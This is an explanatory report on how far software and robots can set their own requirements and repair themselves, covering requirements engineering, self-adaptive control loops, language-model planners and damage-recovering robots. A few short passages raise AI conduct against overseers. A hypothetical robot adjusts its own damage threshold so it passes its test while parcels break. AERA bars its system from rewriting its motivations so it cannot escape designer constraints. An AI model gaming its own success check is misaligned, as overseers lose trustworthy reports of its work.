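# Can current AI systems set their own design requirements and correct themselves?

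## What a requirement is and what it would take for a system to write its own

A requirement is a statement of what should be true in the world once a system is in use. For example, a lift should come to the floor where someone pressed the button, and a theatre should never sell the same seat twice. Normally, people find out what is lacking, write the requirements, work out what the program has to do to meet them, and then judge whether it did. Researchers in several areas are now automating parts of this work. Some servers reconfigure themselves under load, some robots relearn how to walk after damage, some learning programs invent their own practice problems, and some language models keep running with few or no instructions. The question is to what extent these systems choose their own aims and check and repair the results themselves.

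One common answer is no, because software only executes what its designers specified. Ada Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* (1843) that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed this as Lady Lovelace's objection and shortened it to the statement that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He compared such a machine to a piano string, which sounds when the hammer strikes it and then falls silent. He also asked whether a machine might behave more like an atomic pile above critical size, where one neutron from outside starts a disturbance that keeps growing.

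The objection is true but settles nothing if it means only that every program runs instructions put there by people or by tools that people built. This holds for any possible software, so no experiment could count against it. A narrower version can be tested. It claims that whatever a system aims at in a given situation, some person had already stated that aim for that kind of situation. Testing this requires an exact account of what people state when they state an aim. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has one.

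### Requirements, specifications and the facts that connect them

*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, separates the machine (a computer with its program) from the environment (the part of the world that the project is about). Requirements belong wholly to the environment. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page that restates the paper's definitions, describes a requirement as a property that expresses what the customer desires. A specification also expresses a desire, but it states what the machine must do, so programmers can implement it directly. Domain knowledge describes how the environment behaves with or without the machine, and expresses no desire.

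A lift shows why all three are necessary. In the example in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), the customer wants the car to stop level with a floor, but the program can only switch a motor and read a sensor in the shaft. Two facts about the equipment connect these actions to the car's position. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. A program that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor.

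Zave and Jackson's relation puts this in one line, with K for domain knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirement:

K, S ⊢ R

The turnstile symbol means that R follows logically from K and S together. Jackson, who writes E where others write K, insists that this is an entailment and not an "if … then" claim about the world. Such a claim would be one more piece of domain knowledge, whereas K and S are meant to be enough to derive R.

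Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* divides K into kinds of statement that differ in whether and how they can fail. Laws of nature always hold. Hypotheses about the setting, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, can stop being true. Expectations concern how people or other components will behave, and the machine cannot enforce them.

The relation also explains why the everyday version of Lovelace's objection is partly right. On Jackson's account, a specification is adequate when a programmer can build the machine from it without knowing anything more about the environment. The finished program therefore normally implements only S, while K and R remain in documents and people's heads. Such a program cannot check whether its specification still serves its purpose, because the program doesn't represent that purpose. But this results from how engineers divide their work, and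 it doesn't show that a machine could not hold K and R as well.

*Requirements Iceberg* (Berry, 2004) quotes the standard IEEE definition of a requirement, which starts from a condition or capability that a user needs. This report uses "need" more broadly, to mean a condition in the surroundings, in people or in the system itself that calls for action, whether or not anyone has stated it. A goal is a state that a system works to bring about. (Some theorists hold that only organisms have goals of their own, a claim discussed later.) A final goal is one that the system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a step towards another goal. A success test is whatever determines whether an attempt worked, such as a suite of software tests, a person, a model acting as judge, or a reward. A reward is a number that scores a system's behaviour, and reinforcement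 learning adjusts the system to earn higher scores.

### A delivery robot on a wet floor

Consider a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. The requirement R is that parcels reach their shelves undamaged. The specification S is that the robot drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes as soon as it detects an object 0.25 m ahead. K contains the assumptions that the floor is dry and that only collisions damage parcels. It also contains a piece of physics, the distance that a vehicle covers while braking:

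d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and μ measures the grip between wheels and floor. Suppose μ is 0.6 on dry concrete. The robot then stops in 0.19 m, with about 6 cm to spare, and R follows.

Now a pipe leaks and μ drops to 0.2. The braking distance triples to 0.57 m, and the robot hits the obstacle it was braking to avoid. The software has no bug, since it does exactly what S specifies. The dry-floor assumption has failed, so R no longer follows. Jackson distinguishes such failures from programming errors. In a real case, an Airbus A320 got into serious trouble landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. Van Lamsweerde suggests the cause may have been an assumption behind the braking logic, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. A plane can move on a film of water without its wheels turning.

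The robot might respond to the leak by slowing down. If S already contains a rule such as "when the wheels slip, drop to 0.9 m/s", then slowing down is ordinary execution, because somebody foresaw wet floors and wrote the response in advance.

If S contains no such rule, the robot has to rewrite S. It must detect that the floor no longer matches K, estimate the new grip, and calculate a speed from which it can again stop within 0.25 m. That speed is √(2 × 0.2 × 9.81 × 0.25), just under 1 m/s. R is unchanged, and the new S satisfies it under the changed facts. Engineers routinely make this kind of repair. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car handbrake that releases when engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver then wants to move off. On a hot day, the air conditioning also raises engine speed. The engineer can exclude that case, or have the driver press a button instead of relying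 on engine speed. To make the same repair, a machine would need K and R in a form it could compute with. Few programs contain them, apart from some self-adaptive software that keeps a copy of its requirements while it runs.

Both robots slow down at the puddle, so an onlooker could not tell them apart. They differ in who worked out that they should slow down, and finding that out requires looking at the code or the training.

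Suppose instead that the robot messages the shift manager that the aisle is slippery. R concerns parcels. People walking through the warehouse need to know about a leak, but nobody wrote that they should be told, so the robot is acting on an unwritten requirement. Whether it can do so depends partly on its equipment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request whenever the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do that with conventional lift equipment, because none of the signals it receives identifies individual passengers. Similarly, a robot with no speaker or network link could detect the danger, but no specification would enable it to warn anyone.

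The source of the new requirement also matters. If the designers gave the robot a broad goal such as "keep the warehouse safe", warning people is an instrumental goal that serves the final goal they supplied. If they gave it only R, the requirement came from somewhere else, and the claim that software only executes what its designers specified is harder to defend.

The last possibility is that the robot drops R, leaving the parcels where they are and parking across the aisle to keep people out of the water. Van Lamsweerde points out that engineers can negotiate or weaken a statement of what should be the case, but not a statement of what is the case. The deliveries are therefore negotiable, unlike the leak, but the warehouse's owners would normally do the negotiating. To do it alone, the robot needs at least one other goal and some way of weighing the two. If its designers ranked people's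 safety above deliveries, the robot is still following their ranking, but if it arrived at the ranking itself, it has changed its own purpose.

### What such a robot would have to be able to do

The robot in this example needs several capabilities. It needs sensors that can check the assumption that failed; a camera used to detect obstacles may not pick up a thin film of water. It needs a model of its surroundings to predict how the water will affect its braking, and a model of itself because a wet floor and worn brake pads can both cause a 30 cm overshoot. It needs to generate goals, at least instrumental ones like "stay below 1 m/s in aisle 4". It also needs a test of success and a way to correct its behaviour when it fails the test. To warn people unprompted or abandon a delivery, it must be able to revise its original goals.

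The success test deserves more suspicion than the other items. Requirements, as Jackson observes, typically concern things several causal steps from the machine, and the machine only has access to what it shares with the environment. The robot cannot look inside a parcel, but it can read an accelerometer, so its test for "undamaged" will be something like "no shock above 2 g". A damaged parcel can pass this test. A vase may crack at 1.5 g, and a loose sensor will let every delivery pass. If the robot is also allowed to adjust the threshold, it can pass its own test even when every parcel is damaged.

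*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) gives a comparable list of nine requirements as the basis for AERA, a control architecture that starts from a small amount of code written by its designers and extends itself. The requirements include a model of the environment, a model of the system itself, and long operation without the designers' help. The system repairs itself as part of its normal operation, by recording whether each goal and prediction came true and discarding pieces of knowledge that keep predicting badly. The list also includes capabilities that the warehouse story leaves out, such as control of attention and planning in real time. These are needed because computing power and time are always short, and a robot sliding towards a shelf doesn't have time to re-derive its specification from first principles.

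AERA generates new goals from its knowledge, which consists of small models that each link a cause to an effect. It runs a model forwards to predict the effect of an observed cause, and backwards to turn a desired effect into the sub-goal of bringing about its cause. A model linking "below 1 m/s on a wet floor" with "stops within 0.25 m" would turn the goal of stopping in time into the sub-goal of slowing down. This mechanism covers rewriting S quite well, but every goal it produces descends from one the machine already had, so the goal of warning passers-by could emerge only if the original mission included something about people.

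Nivel and colleagues deliberately limit how far their system can revise its goals, an approach they call bounded autonomy. Designers supply the mission, including its goals and constraints. The machine may postpone or discard parts of the mission when resources run out, but it may never rewrite the component that manages its motivations, since that could let it escape the designers' constraints. Their stated reason is control, not technical difficulty, and it would apply to most systems that anyone would want to put in a warehouse. Their prototype learned to hold a real-time dialogue with people by observing such dialogues. This is evidence about the learning parts of the list, but not about revising final goals.

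Researchers on self-adaptive software started from a similar assumption. *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems (SEfIAS)* (eds. Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu, 2019) reports on a seminar whose working group on goals described systems as having predefined goals before they run. The same group considered it an unsolved problem to turn a human need into a goal that a machine can process, since existing methods took a great deal of human work and lost information. Another group at the seminar said that goals may change during operation, either because stakeholders redefine them or because unforeseen situations force a readjustment. These two cases are very different when asking whether a system sets its own requirements, and telling them apart requires knowing what people did and what the system did.

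### Five questions to ask of any system

The following questions come from the warehouse example and not from any published standard.

1. Who notices the need?
2. Who sets the goal?
3. Who writes the success test?
4. Who finds and repairs failures?
5. Can the system revise the goal or the test?

People did nearly everything for the robot with a built-in rule for slipping wheels. They foresaw the need and wrote the goal, the test and the repair, so the robot only has to register the slip. The robot that rewrites S finds and repairs the failure itself, but people still wrote its goal and test. The robot that messages the shift manager has identified a need that nobody had pointed out to it. It may have set a goal too, depending on how broad its instructions were.

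Whether a system sets its own requirements is a matter of degree, partly because people can state an aim at any level of generality, from "drive at 1.5 m/s" through "deliver parcels undamaged" to "run this warehouse well". The vaguer the aim, the more of the actual requirement the system has to supply. The division of work between people and machine also depends on the design. Van Lamsweerde compares several ways to release a handbrake. The driver might press a button, speak a command, or do neither and leave the machine to infer from other signals that the driver wants to start. The need is the same in every version, but with the button the driver has to recognise and state it each time, while with inference the machine does part of the recognising, using signals that an engineer chose.

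Language models make this distinction even less clear. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, memory and the power to act. (Requirements engineering uses the word more broadly, and Jackson applies it to people, devices and programs.) An agent in charge of deliveries might well warn the staff about the leak, though no one wrote that requirement for this warehouse. But its training text contains many wet floors and warning signs, and the people who trained it to be helpful had cases of this general kind in mind. The agent itself would notice that this aisle needed a warning that day, but it would have learned from human writing that a wet floor is something to warn people about.

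The five answers can also vary independently. A robot can be very ingenious at repairing itself while pursuing a goal it cannot change. A chatbot can propose a dozen new goals in a minute and have no way to check whether it achieved any of them.

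## Self-adaptive software that works within requirements written in advance

In 2001 IBM started a programme called autonomic computing to develop software that could manage itself. Computer networks had become so complicated that companies struggled to find enough skilled administrators to run them. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess set out the idea in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). Administrators would set the system's aims by writing general policies, and the system would configure, repair, optimise and protect itself according to those policies.

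Later definitions keep this division. Yang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Review on Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems*, trace the first definition to Laddaga, who described self-adaptive software as evaluating its own behaviour and changing it when it isn't working as intended or could do better. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes software that adjusts itself to meet "user-defined goals" under conditions that engineers could hardly have handled in advance.

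### The control loop

Engineers usually build a self-adaptive system in two parts. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the target system, which does the useful work, from the autonomic manager, which can change the target system while it runs. The manager repeats four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute (*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, 2025). All four draw on a shared store of knowledge, so engineers call the loop MAPE-K. According to *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), this knowledge consists of models that the manager maintains at runtime.

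Researchers often test managers on SWIM, a simulated website whose pages have basic and optional content. The manager can cope with heavy traffic by adding servers or by turning down a "dimmer", which sets the share of responses that include the optional content. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example in which the average response time should stay below 750 milliseconds but has risen to 900.

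Monitoring supplies the 900 ms reading, along with the rate of requests and how busy the servers are. The analysis step compares the reading with the limit and looks for an explanation. A standard formula from queueing theory helps here. It puts a server's average response time at

1 / (c − a)

where c is the number of requests the server can complete per second and a is the number that arrive. Suppose there are two servers, each able to complete 20 full pages a second, and each receives 18.9 requests. The formula gives about 0.9 seconds, which matches the reading. The servers are working properly but have too much to do.

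In the planning step, the manager compares remedies. A third server would cut the load to 12.6 requests a second each and the response time to about 0.14 seconds, but a new server in SWIM takes a minute to start, while the dimmer works at once. If a basic page takes 60% of the work of a full one, lowering the dimmer from 1 to 0.7 reduces the average work per page to 88% of a full page's. Each server can then complete 22.7 pages a second, which cuts the response time to about 0.26 seconds. A sensible plan is to lower the dimmer now, start a third server, and restore the full pages once it is running. The execution step turns this plan into commands, and the next round of monitoring checks whether it worked.

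This manager resembles the warehouse robot that calculated a new speed on the wet floor. It works out a new specification from some domain knowledge (the queueing formula) and a measurable stand-in for the requirement (750 ms). A simpler manager might just follow a rule such as "above 750 ms, set the dimmer to 0.7", and would be more like the robot with a built-in response to slipping wheels.

The manager also needs a value for the optional content, which people supply. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) gives the revenue formula for SWIM as (1 − d) × basic revenue + d × optional revenue, where d is the dimmer value. If a basic page earns 1 cent and a full page earns 1.5 cents, dimming to 0.7 lowers the average from 1.5 to 1.35 cents. In one of the paper's scenarios, the dimmer could not rise above 0, and the controller removed servers to save money. The paper presents this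 as adaptation to a shift in goals, but the shift was part of the scenario and the controller only responded to it.

The loop works badly when the cause of a failure is missing from its knowledge. If an overloaded database were slowing the pages, the formula would still recommend more web servers, which wouldn't help. *Requirements-driven Dynamic Adaptation to Mitigate Runtime Uncertainties for Self-adaptive Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a level-crossing controller with a similar limit. In good light it closes the gates 4 seconds after detecting a train, and below 20 lux it may close them sooner. It scores safety and drivers' convenience from 0 to 1 and looks for a good compromise. But the only outside conditions in its model are light and traffic, so it would treat an icy road at noon as safe. When planning fails, the unforeseen condition should be added to the model,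 but someone or something must first work out what that condition is. The icy road wouldn't make planning fail, so it wouldn't trigger this step.

### Requirements with room to give

Sometimes no available plan satisfies the requirement. If a requirement can only be met or broken, the manager cannot rank a near miss above a total failure. *RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) presents a requirements language that addresses this problem. In its example, an office system synchronises Alice's contact list across her phones and computer. The ordinary requirement is that synchronisation SHALL start when she enters the room and every 30 minutes after that. In the relaxed version, it SHALL start AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE after she enters, and then at intervals AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 30 minutes.

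RELAX defines these phrases in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A membership function gives the degree for each case. Suppose the engineers will tolerate a deviation of up to 15 minutes. A simple membership function for an interval of t minutes would then be:

m(t) = max(0, 1 − |t − 30| / 15)

An interval of 30 minutes scores 1, 36 minutes scores 0.6, 42 minutes scores 0.2, and 45 minutes or more scores 0. If a network fault leaves the system a choice between 36 and 42 minutes, it can now rank 36 as better, whereas the original requirement would count both as failures.

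A relaxed requirement specifies how much deviation is acceptable but not how to respond to a fault, so the system may use a remedy that nobody listed. Engineers could instead write an exception for each fault, such as having a broken device receive its data through a neighbouring one. Whittle and colleagues object that the list of alternatives would keep growing and still cover only the faults that somebody thought of.

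People still examine each requirement to decide whether the system may relax it, and they mark the essential ones as invariants, which must always hold. They also list the relevant facts about the environment (where Alice is), the sensors available (motion detectors), and how to infer those facts from the sensor readings. Whittle and colleagues want the language to cover cases where the requirements must change, such as when a space probe comes across a scientific opportunity its designers had not foreseen. Relaxing a routine duty could give the probe time to pursue the opportunity, but the probe could not work out from the relaxed requirement that the opportunity was worth pursuing.

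### Requirements that the program can inspect

To reason about its requirements, a program needs a copy of them in a form it can use. *Requirements-Aware Systems*, by Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues, proposes keeping goals, requirements and domain assumptions as objects in the running program's memory. The program or its maintainers could then look up which sub-goals serve a goal, which component is responsible for it, and which assumptions it depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the program could trace which requirements were at risk. This would be a general solution to the wet-floor problem.

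The proposal also links the objects to the software, so that changing a requirement changes how the system behaves. Its suggested operations include add_requirement, delete_requirement and replace_goal. The add_requirement operation only provides a place to put a new requirement, and something else has to supply the content and decide that it belongs there. Sawyer and colleagues expect that unanticipated situations may create entirely new requirements, and they said that no technique they knew of could handle that degree of change. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't report a finished system. They suggest that letting people query the requirements may matter more than letting the software do so.

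*Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Silva Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2010) takes a more limited step with awareness requirements, which are requirements about whether other requirements succeed or fail. For the website, one might be that the 750 ms limit must hold for 95% of requests each day. One slow page would then break the limit but not the awareness requirement, while a day with 10% of requests late would break both. This gives the manager a more precise reason to act than "something went wrong". As *Awareness and Adaptivity Requirements* explains, awareness requirements can also refer to quality constraints and domain assumptions, and a feedback loop is the natural way to implement them.

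Evolution requirements state in advance how a requirement may change when it keeps failing. An engineer might write that after three bad days in a row, the website's limit rises from 750 ms to 1 second until traffic falls. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues borrow the distinction between adaptation and evolution from biology, where individuals adapt and species evolve. By that comparison, the website evolves on the fourth day, because its requirement has changed. The system does revise its success test, which few programs do, but only by applying a revision for which the engineer has already chosen the trigger, the new limit and the condition for going back.

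### Language models in the loop

Most recent projects use language models to plan within fixed goals, though the models might seem well suited to removing this restriction because they can write a requirement in plain English for almost any situation.

POLARIS, the system that Pandey and colleagues built, is a good example. When a website's response time passes the limit, a fast controller with fixed rules reacts immediately. Otherwise a language model, the planner, reviews past events, tests possible actions in a predictive model of the website and proposes one. A separate checker rejects proposals that break hard limits, such as a maximum of three servers. A second language model, the meta-learner, periodically reviews the record and edits the planner's thresholds and instructions. In the paper's example, it detects that emergencies tend to follow when servers are 80% busy, and it lowers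 the danger threshold from 90% to 80% so that the planner adds a server earlier.

The researchers ran POLARIS on SWIM with recorded web traffic. They compared it with fixed rules and with earlier controllers, including Cobra and PLA, which use mathematical models that engineers prepare in advance. SWIM's utility score combines the results into one number.

| Controller | Responses with optional content | Late responses | Average servers | Total utility |
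|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (Reactive 1) | 91.1% | 28.8% | 2.45 | 2,647 |
| PLA | 69.1% | 0.6% | 2.80 | 5,306 |
| Cobra | 89.0% | 3.3% | 3.00 | 5,378 |
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 95.1% | 6.2% | 2.82 | 5,445 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash | 94.4% | 6.0% | 2.70 | 5,294 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash, no meta-learner | 89.3% | 18.2% | 2.40 | 3,904 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that POLARIS beats the earlier methods. It clearly beats the fixed rules, but its best version leads Cobra by only about 1% and has nearly twice as many late responses. The figures for Cobra and PLA also come from an earlier study, so such a small difference may not mean much. Removing the meta-learner has a much larger effect, tripling late responses and reducing utility by about a quarter. This is decent evidence that the system improves its own method of repair.

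People, not the meta-learner, set the aims by writing the response-time target, the server limit and the utility score. The instructions the meta-learner edits contain some performance targets as well as working thresholds, so it might be able to loosen a target. But the changes the paper describes are to parameters, reasoning steps and rules of thumb, and loosening a target would not change how SWIM calculates the utility score.

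In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) give the language model less control over the success test. One of their tasks is a simulated robot that must visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move works as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips sideways. The requirements include reaching each place with a probability of at least 0.8. A language model writes a list of rules for the robot, and a program called PRISM calculates the worst-case probabilities on a given map. If the rules fail, the language model receives a report of where and why and revises them.

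The team developed the rules on small maps and tested them on others, most of them larger. On maps with randomly placed obstacles, rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 met every requirement on 91% of the test maps, against 77% for the best alternative, a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The language model's first attempts passed on 76%, and asking it repeatedly without feedback raised this only to 77%, so the external check accounts for much of the gain. The check depends on an accurate description of the map. If the floor is more slippery than the 0.7 implies, the calculated probability no longer holds.

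In one example, the current rules have a worst case of 0.793, below the required 0.8. The system rejects them and generates new ones that reach 0.822. When it cannot find rules that pass, it postpones the run. It cannot accept 0.793 as good enough. RELAX would have allowed that if an engineer had written the slack into the requirement.

Other designs require the system to ask a person. In *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026), when no valid plan exists, a language model works out why and proposes a change to the model of what the equipment can do, but a person must confirm the change before the system applies it. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) goes further and forbids its agent to guess when the user's request is vague, so the agent has to stop and let the user choose. Both designs get unstated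 requirements from a person, which seems reasonable when the person is available.

*Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to adding its own requirements. Robol and Giorgini criticise existing adaptive systems for pursuing only goals fixed at design time. Their agent starts with a written description of a simulated world and a few basic commands, but no goals specific to that world. When it perceives something it cannot use with its current knowledge and goals, a language model proposes new goals and writes code to pursue them. The agent tests the code, keeps what works and discards the rest. In preliminary experiments it found workable goals, but it had trouble retaining useful behaviour and became less reliable as the world grew more complex.

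Nobody wrote those goals into the agent, but its designers could have guessed them. The agent's world is modelled on Deliveroo.js, a parcel-delivery game, and a language model that reads a description of such a world will probably suggest delivering parcels. The paper, a three-page abstract, shows that software can fill in a missing goal from a description of its surroundings, but it gives no success rates and doesn't specify what counts as a behaviour that works. None of these projects demonstrates a system adding a requirement that its designers had not foreseen.

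### Answers to the five questions

Whether engineers or the manager detect a need depends on how specific it is. Engineers noticed that visitors dislike slow pages, while the manager detects that today's traffic is about to make the pages slow. People also set the goal in nearly every case, although the manager adds instrumental goals, such as starting a third server. The main exception is Robol and Giorgini's agent, which generates goals from a description.

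People also set the success test, whether it is a 750 ms limit, a utility score or a probability of 0.8. These systems act most independently when finding and repairing failures. They detect the failure, choose a remedy and check the result, and POLARIS also improves how it chooses.

A system can revise its goal or test only within bounds an engineer has set, either by using the slack in a relaxed requirement or by applying a change from an evolution requirement. If the website's visitors stopped caring about speed and began to worry about privacy, the software managing the site would keep adding servers.

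## Robots that detect damage to their bodies and relearn how to move

A robot that has lost part of a leg keeps sending its motors the commands that used to make it walk, because its program was designed for an intact body. Robots that handle such faults usually diagnose them with dedicated sensors and then choose a contingency plan that engineers prepared. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, point out that this fails when the diagnosis is wrong or when nobody prepared a suitable plan.

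The robot could instead try movements until something works, but this takes a long time. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, cite a damaged snake-like robot that needed about 600 trials over ten hours, and a four-legged robot with a broken leg that needed about 670 over two hours. The computer scientist Josh Bongard told Scientific American that so much experimenting would be too risky for a planetary rover, which might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. He and others therefore looked for ways to do most of the experimenting in a computer model.

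### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006 Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that recovers from damage by working out what its body is like. It has eight motorised joints and two sensors that measure how far its body tilts. Its program includes a physics simulator and specifies that the body has eight limb segments, but not how they connect. The robot has to build a self-model, an internal representation of its body that predicts the effects of its actions.

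The robot starts with a random movement and records the tilt. A search program then generates 15 candidate self-models, which are simulated bodies that would have tilted by about the same amount. Quite different bodies can fit the same readings, so the program looks for the movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differ most. For example, one candidate might have a long right leg and another a short one. Lifting the left leg would not help to choose between them if both predict a tilt of 5°, but pushing down with the right leg would if they predict 20° and 8°. A reading of 9° would favour the short leg, and the next round of candidates would build on that model.

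After 16 movements, the program picks the self-model that best predicts all the readings. It then searches in simulation for a gait (a repeating pattern of leg movements) that moves the modeled body forward, and the robot walks with that gait.

The researchers tested recovery by removing the lower part of one leg. Relearning starts when the sensor readings no longer fit the self-model or when a signal arrives from outside. The robot then makes another 16 movements, starting from its previous self-model and adjusting the lengths of the limbs. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and over 30 runs the robot's estimate of its length was wrong by 2.2 cm on average. Two versions of the program that used random movements were wrong by 4.6 and 5.6 cm. Choosing informative movements therefore at least halved the error without extra trials. The robot also found a new gait that moved it forward.

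Learning the whole body from nothing was less reliable. Only 13 of 30 runs found the correct arrangement of limbs, although the two comparisons that used random movements did worse, with 7 and 8. The robot cannot see its own body to check which arrangement is right, but it can measure how much its candidate self-models disagree. Runs with less disagreement tended to have more accurate self-models, though the correlation was modest (0.43). The researchers used the self-model from the run with the most agreement for the walking and damage tests.

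The method's test of success is also weak. The robot's sensors measure tilt and joint angles but don't directly measure how far it has walked, so it judges a gait by how far the simulated body travels. This worked tolerably well on the original robot, which clearly moved forward, though the real distances differed from the predictions. When Koos and colleagues tried the method on a six-legged robot with 18 motors, it found no working gait after any of the damage they tested. Some of the self-models were wrong, and some gaits that worked in simulation failed on the real robot. Because they used their own version of the method on a more complicated robot, their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that a handful of movements is too few to identify a body with many joints.

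### Recovery without a diagnosis

Koos and colleagues proposed a method called T-Resilience, in which the robot keeps its self-model of the intact body and learns where the predictions go wrong. Their six-legged robot carries a depth camera, and software uses the images to estimate how far the robot has moved. A search program develops 100 candidate gaits in simulation. From time to time the robot tries one of them for three seconds, and the program calculates the error:

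T = |predicted distance − measured distance|

Say the robot has lost its right middle leg. The simulation predicts 0.70 m for a gait that pushes hard with that leg, but the robot covers only 0.10 m, so the error T is 0.60 m. For a gait that barely uses the leg, the simulation predicts 0.60 m and the robot covers 0.56 m, so T is 0.04 m. A learning program relates these errors to the pattern of footfalls and estimates T for gaits that the robot hasn't tried. The search then favours gaits that are fast in simulation and have a small estimated error. The robot ends up avoiding gaits that rely on the missing leg, although nothing in its program represents the leg as missing.

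T-Resilience takes 25 tests and about 20 minutes to find a new gait, and most of that time is spent computing. The robot can detect damage from a large gap between the predicted and measured distances. A standard gait designed by engineers covered 0.78 m in three seconds on the intact robot and at most 0.26 m after damage. T-Resilience found gaits that covered between 0.30 and 0.65 m. It did worst when the robot lost a hind leg, because about half of the tests tipped the robot over and the program did not use those tests. With that damage, it did statistically no better than a simple search that made small changes to the gait. Koos and colleagues suggest that after such severe damage the robot should update its self-model after all.

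Cully and colleagues do most of the search before any damage occurs. They describe each gait by the fraction of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A program simulates millions of gaits on the intact robot and keeps the fastest it finds for each combination. This produces a map of about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds, which the program has to compute only once for each robot design.

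When the robot senses a drop in performance, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then corrects the prediction for that gait and for similar ones, so a single trial can rule out a whole family of gaits. The next choice balances high predicted speed against how uncertain the prediction is. The search stops when

measured speed > 0.9 × the highest speed predicted for any gait in the map

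For instance, the robot might try a gait with a predicted speed of 0.35 m/s and reach only 0.05 m/s. The program then lowers its predictions for gaits that use the legs in a similar way. The robot next tries a very different gait and reaches 0.24 m/s. The search ends if the highest prediction left in the map is 0.26 m/s, because 0.24 is more than 90% of 0.26.

Across four kinds of damage, the robot needed a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The table gives median walking speeds in metres per second. The T-Resilience speeds are converted from the distances the robot covered in three seconds.

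| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found with the map | Gait found by T-Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| One middle leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The two methods reach similar speeds in most rows, so the map's main advantage is that the robot recovers in about one minute instead of twenty. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different gait controllers and T-Resilience had only five runs per condition. The map also worked for a robotic arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm was tested with 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints and usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

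The map contains no information about damage, so nobody had to foresee a missing leg. It still works after a leg breaks because its 13,000 varied gaits are likely to include some that hardly use that leg. The designers choose how to describe the gaits, but this choice seems to matter little, since six descriptions picked at random from a list of 63 gave similar results.

The map depends on a good simulator. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) reports on URSA, a system that instead builds its collection of skills on a real four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled joints and legs, URSA lost less performance than a rival learning method in every real-world test except those with a failed back-right leg, though these results come from only two runs. More varied skills don't always help. In simulation, URSA did worse after losing whole legs than a method that kept its skills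 closer to the best known gait.

A short trial can also be a poor guide to how a gait will perform later. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) describes a method that predicts how each stored gait will perform over repeated use and revises the prediction during recovery. It then assesses the chosen gait in a separate period of walking.

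### Self-models learned from cameras

Unlike methods that recover without a diagnosis, self-models can show a mechanic what is broken. Lipson and his colleagues have continued to work on self-models and have replaced the hand-built simulator with neural networks that learn from images. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, surrounded a robot arm with five depth cameras while it moved at random. They collected 7,888 examples of joint angles and the arm's resulting shape, each taking about eight seconds. A network learned from these examples to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space at given joint angles. The robot can use these predictions to plan movements. In simulation, 92 of the 95 paths it planned around an obstacle avoided a collision.

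The arm detects damage when its observed shape differs much more than usual from the predicted one. To find the cause, the program searches for the joint angles that best explain the camera images. After the researchers disconnected one motor, the inferred angle for that joint was always about 90°, whatever the command, which pointed to a broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, all the inferred angles matched the commands, so the arm's shape must have changed. A single observation was enough for this diagnosis, but the program allows for only these two explanations and assumes that they don't occur together. To update the self-model, the researchers collected 50 new examples and trained the network for about eight minutes.

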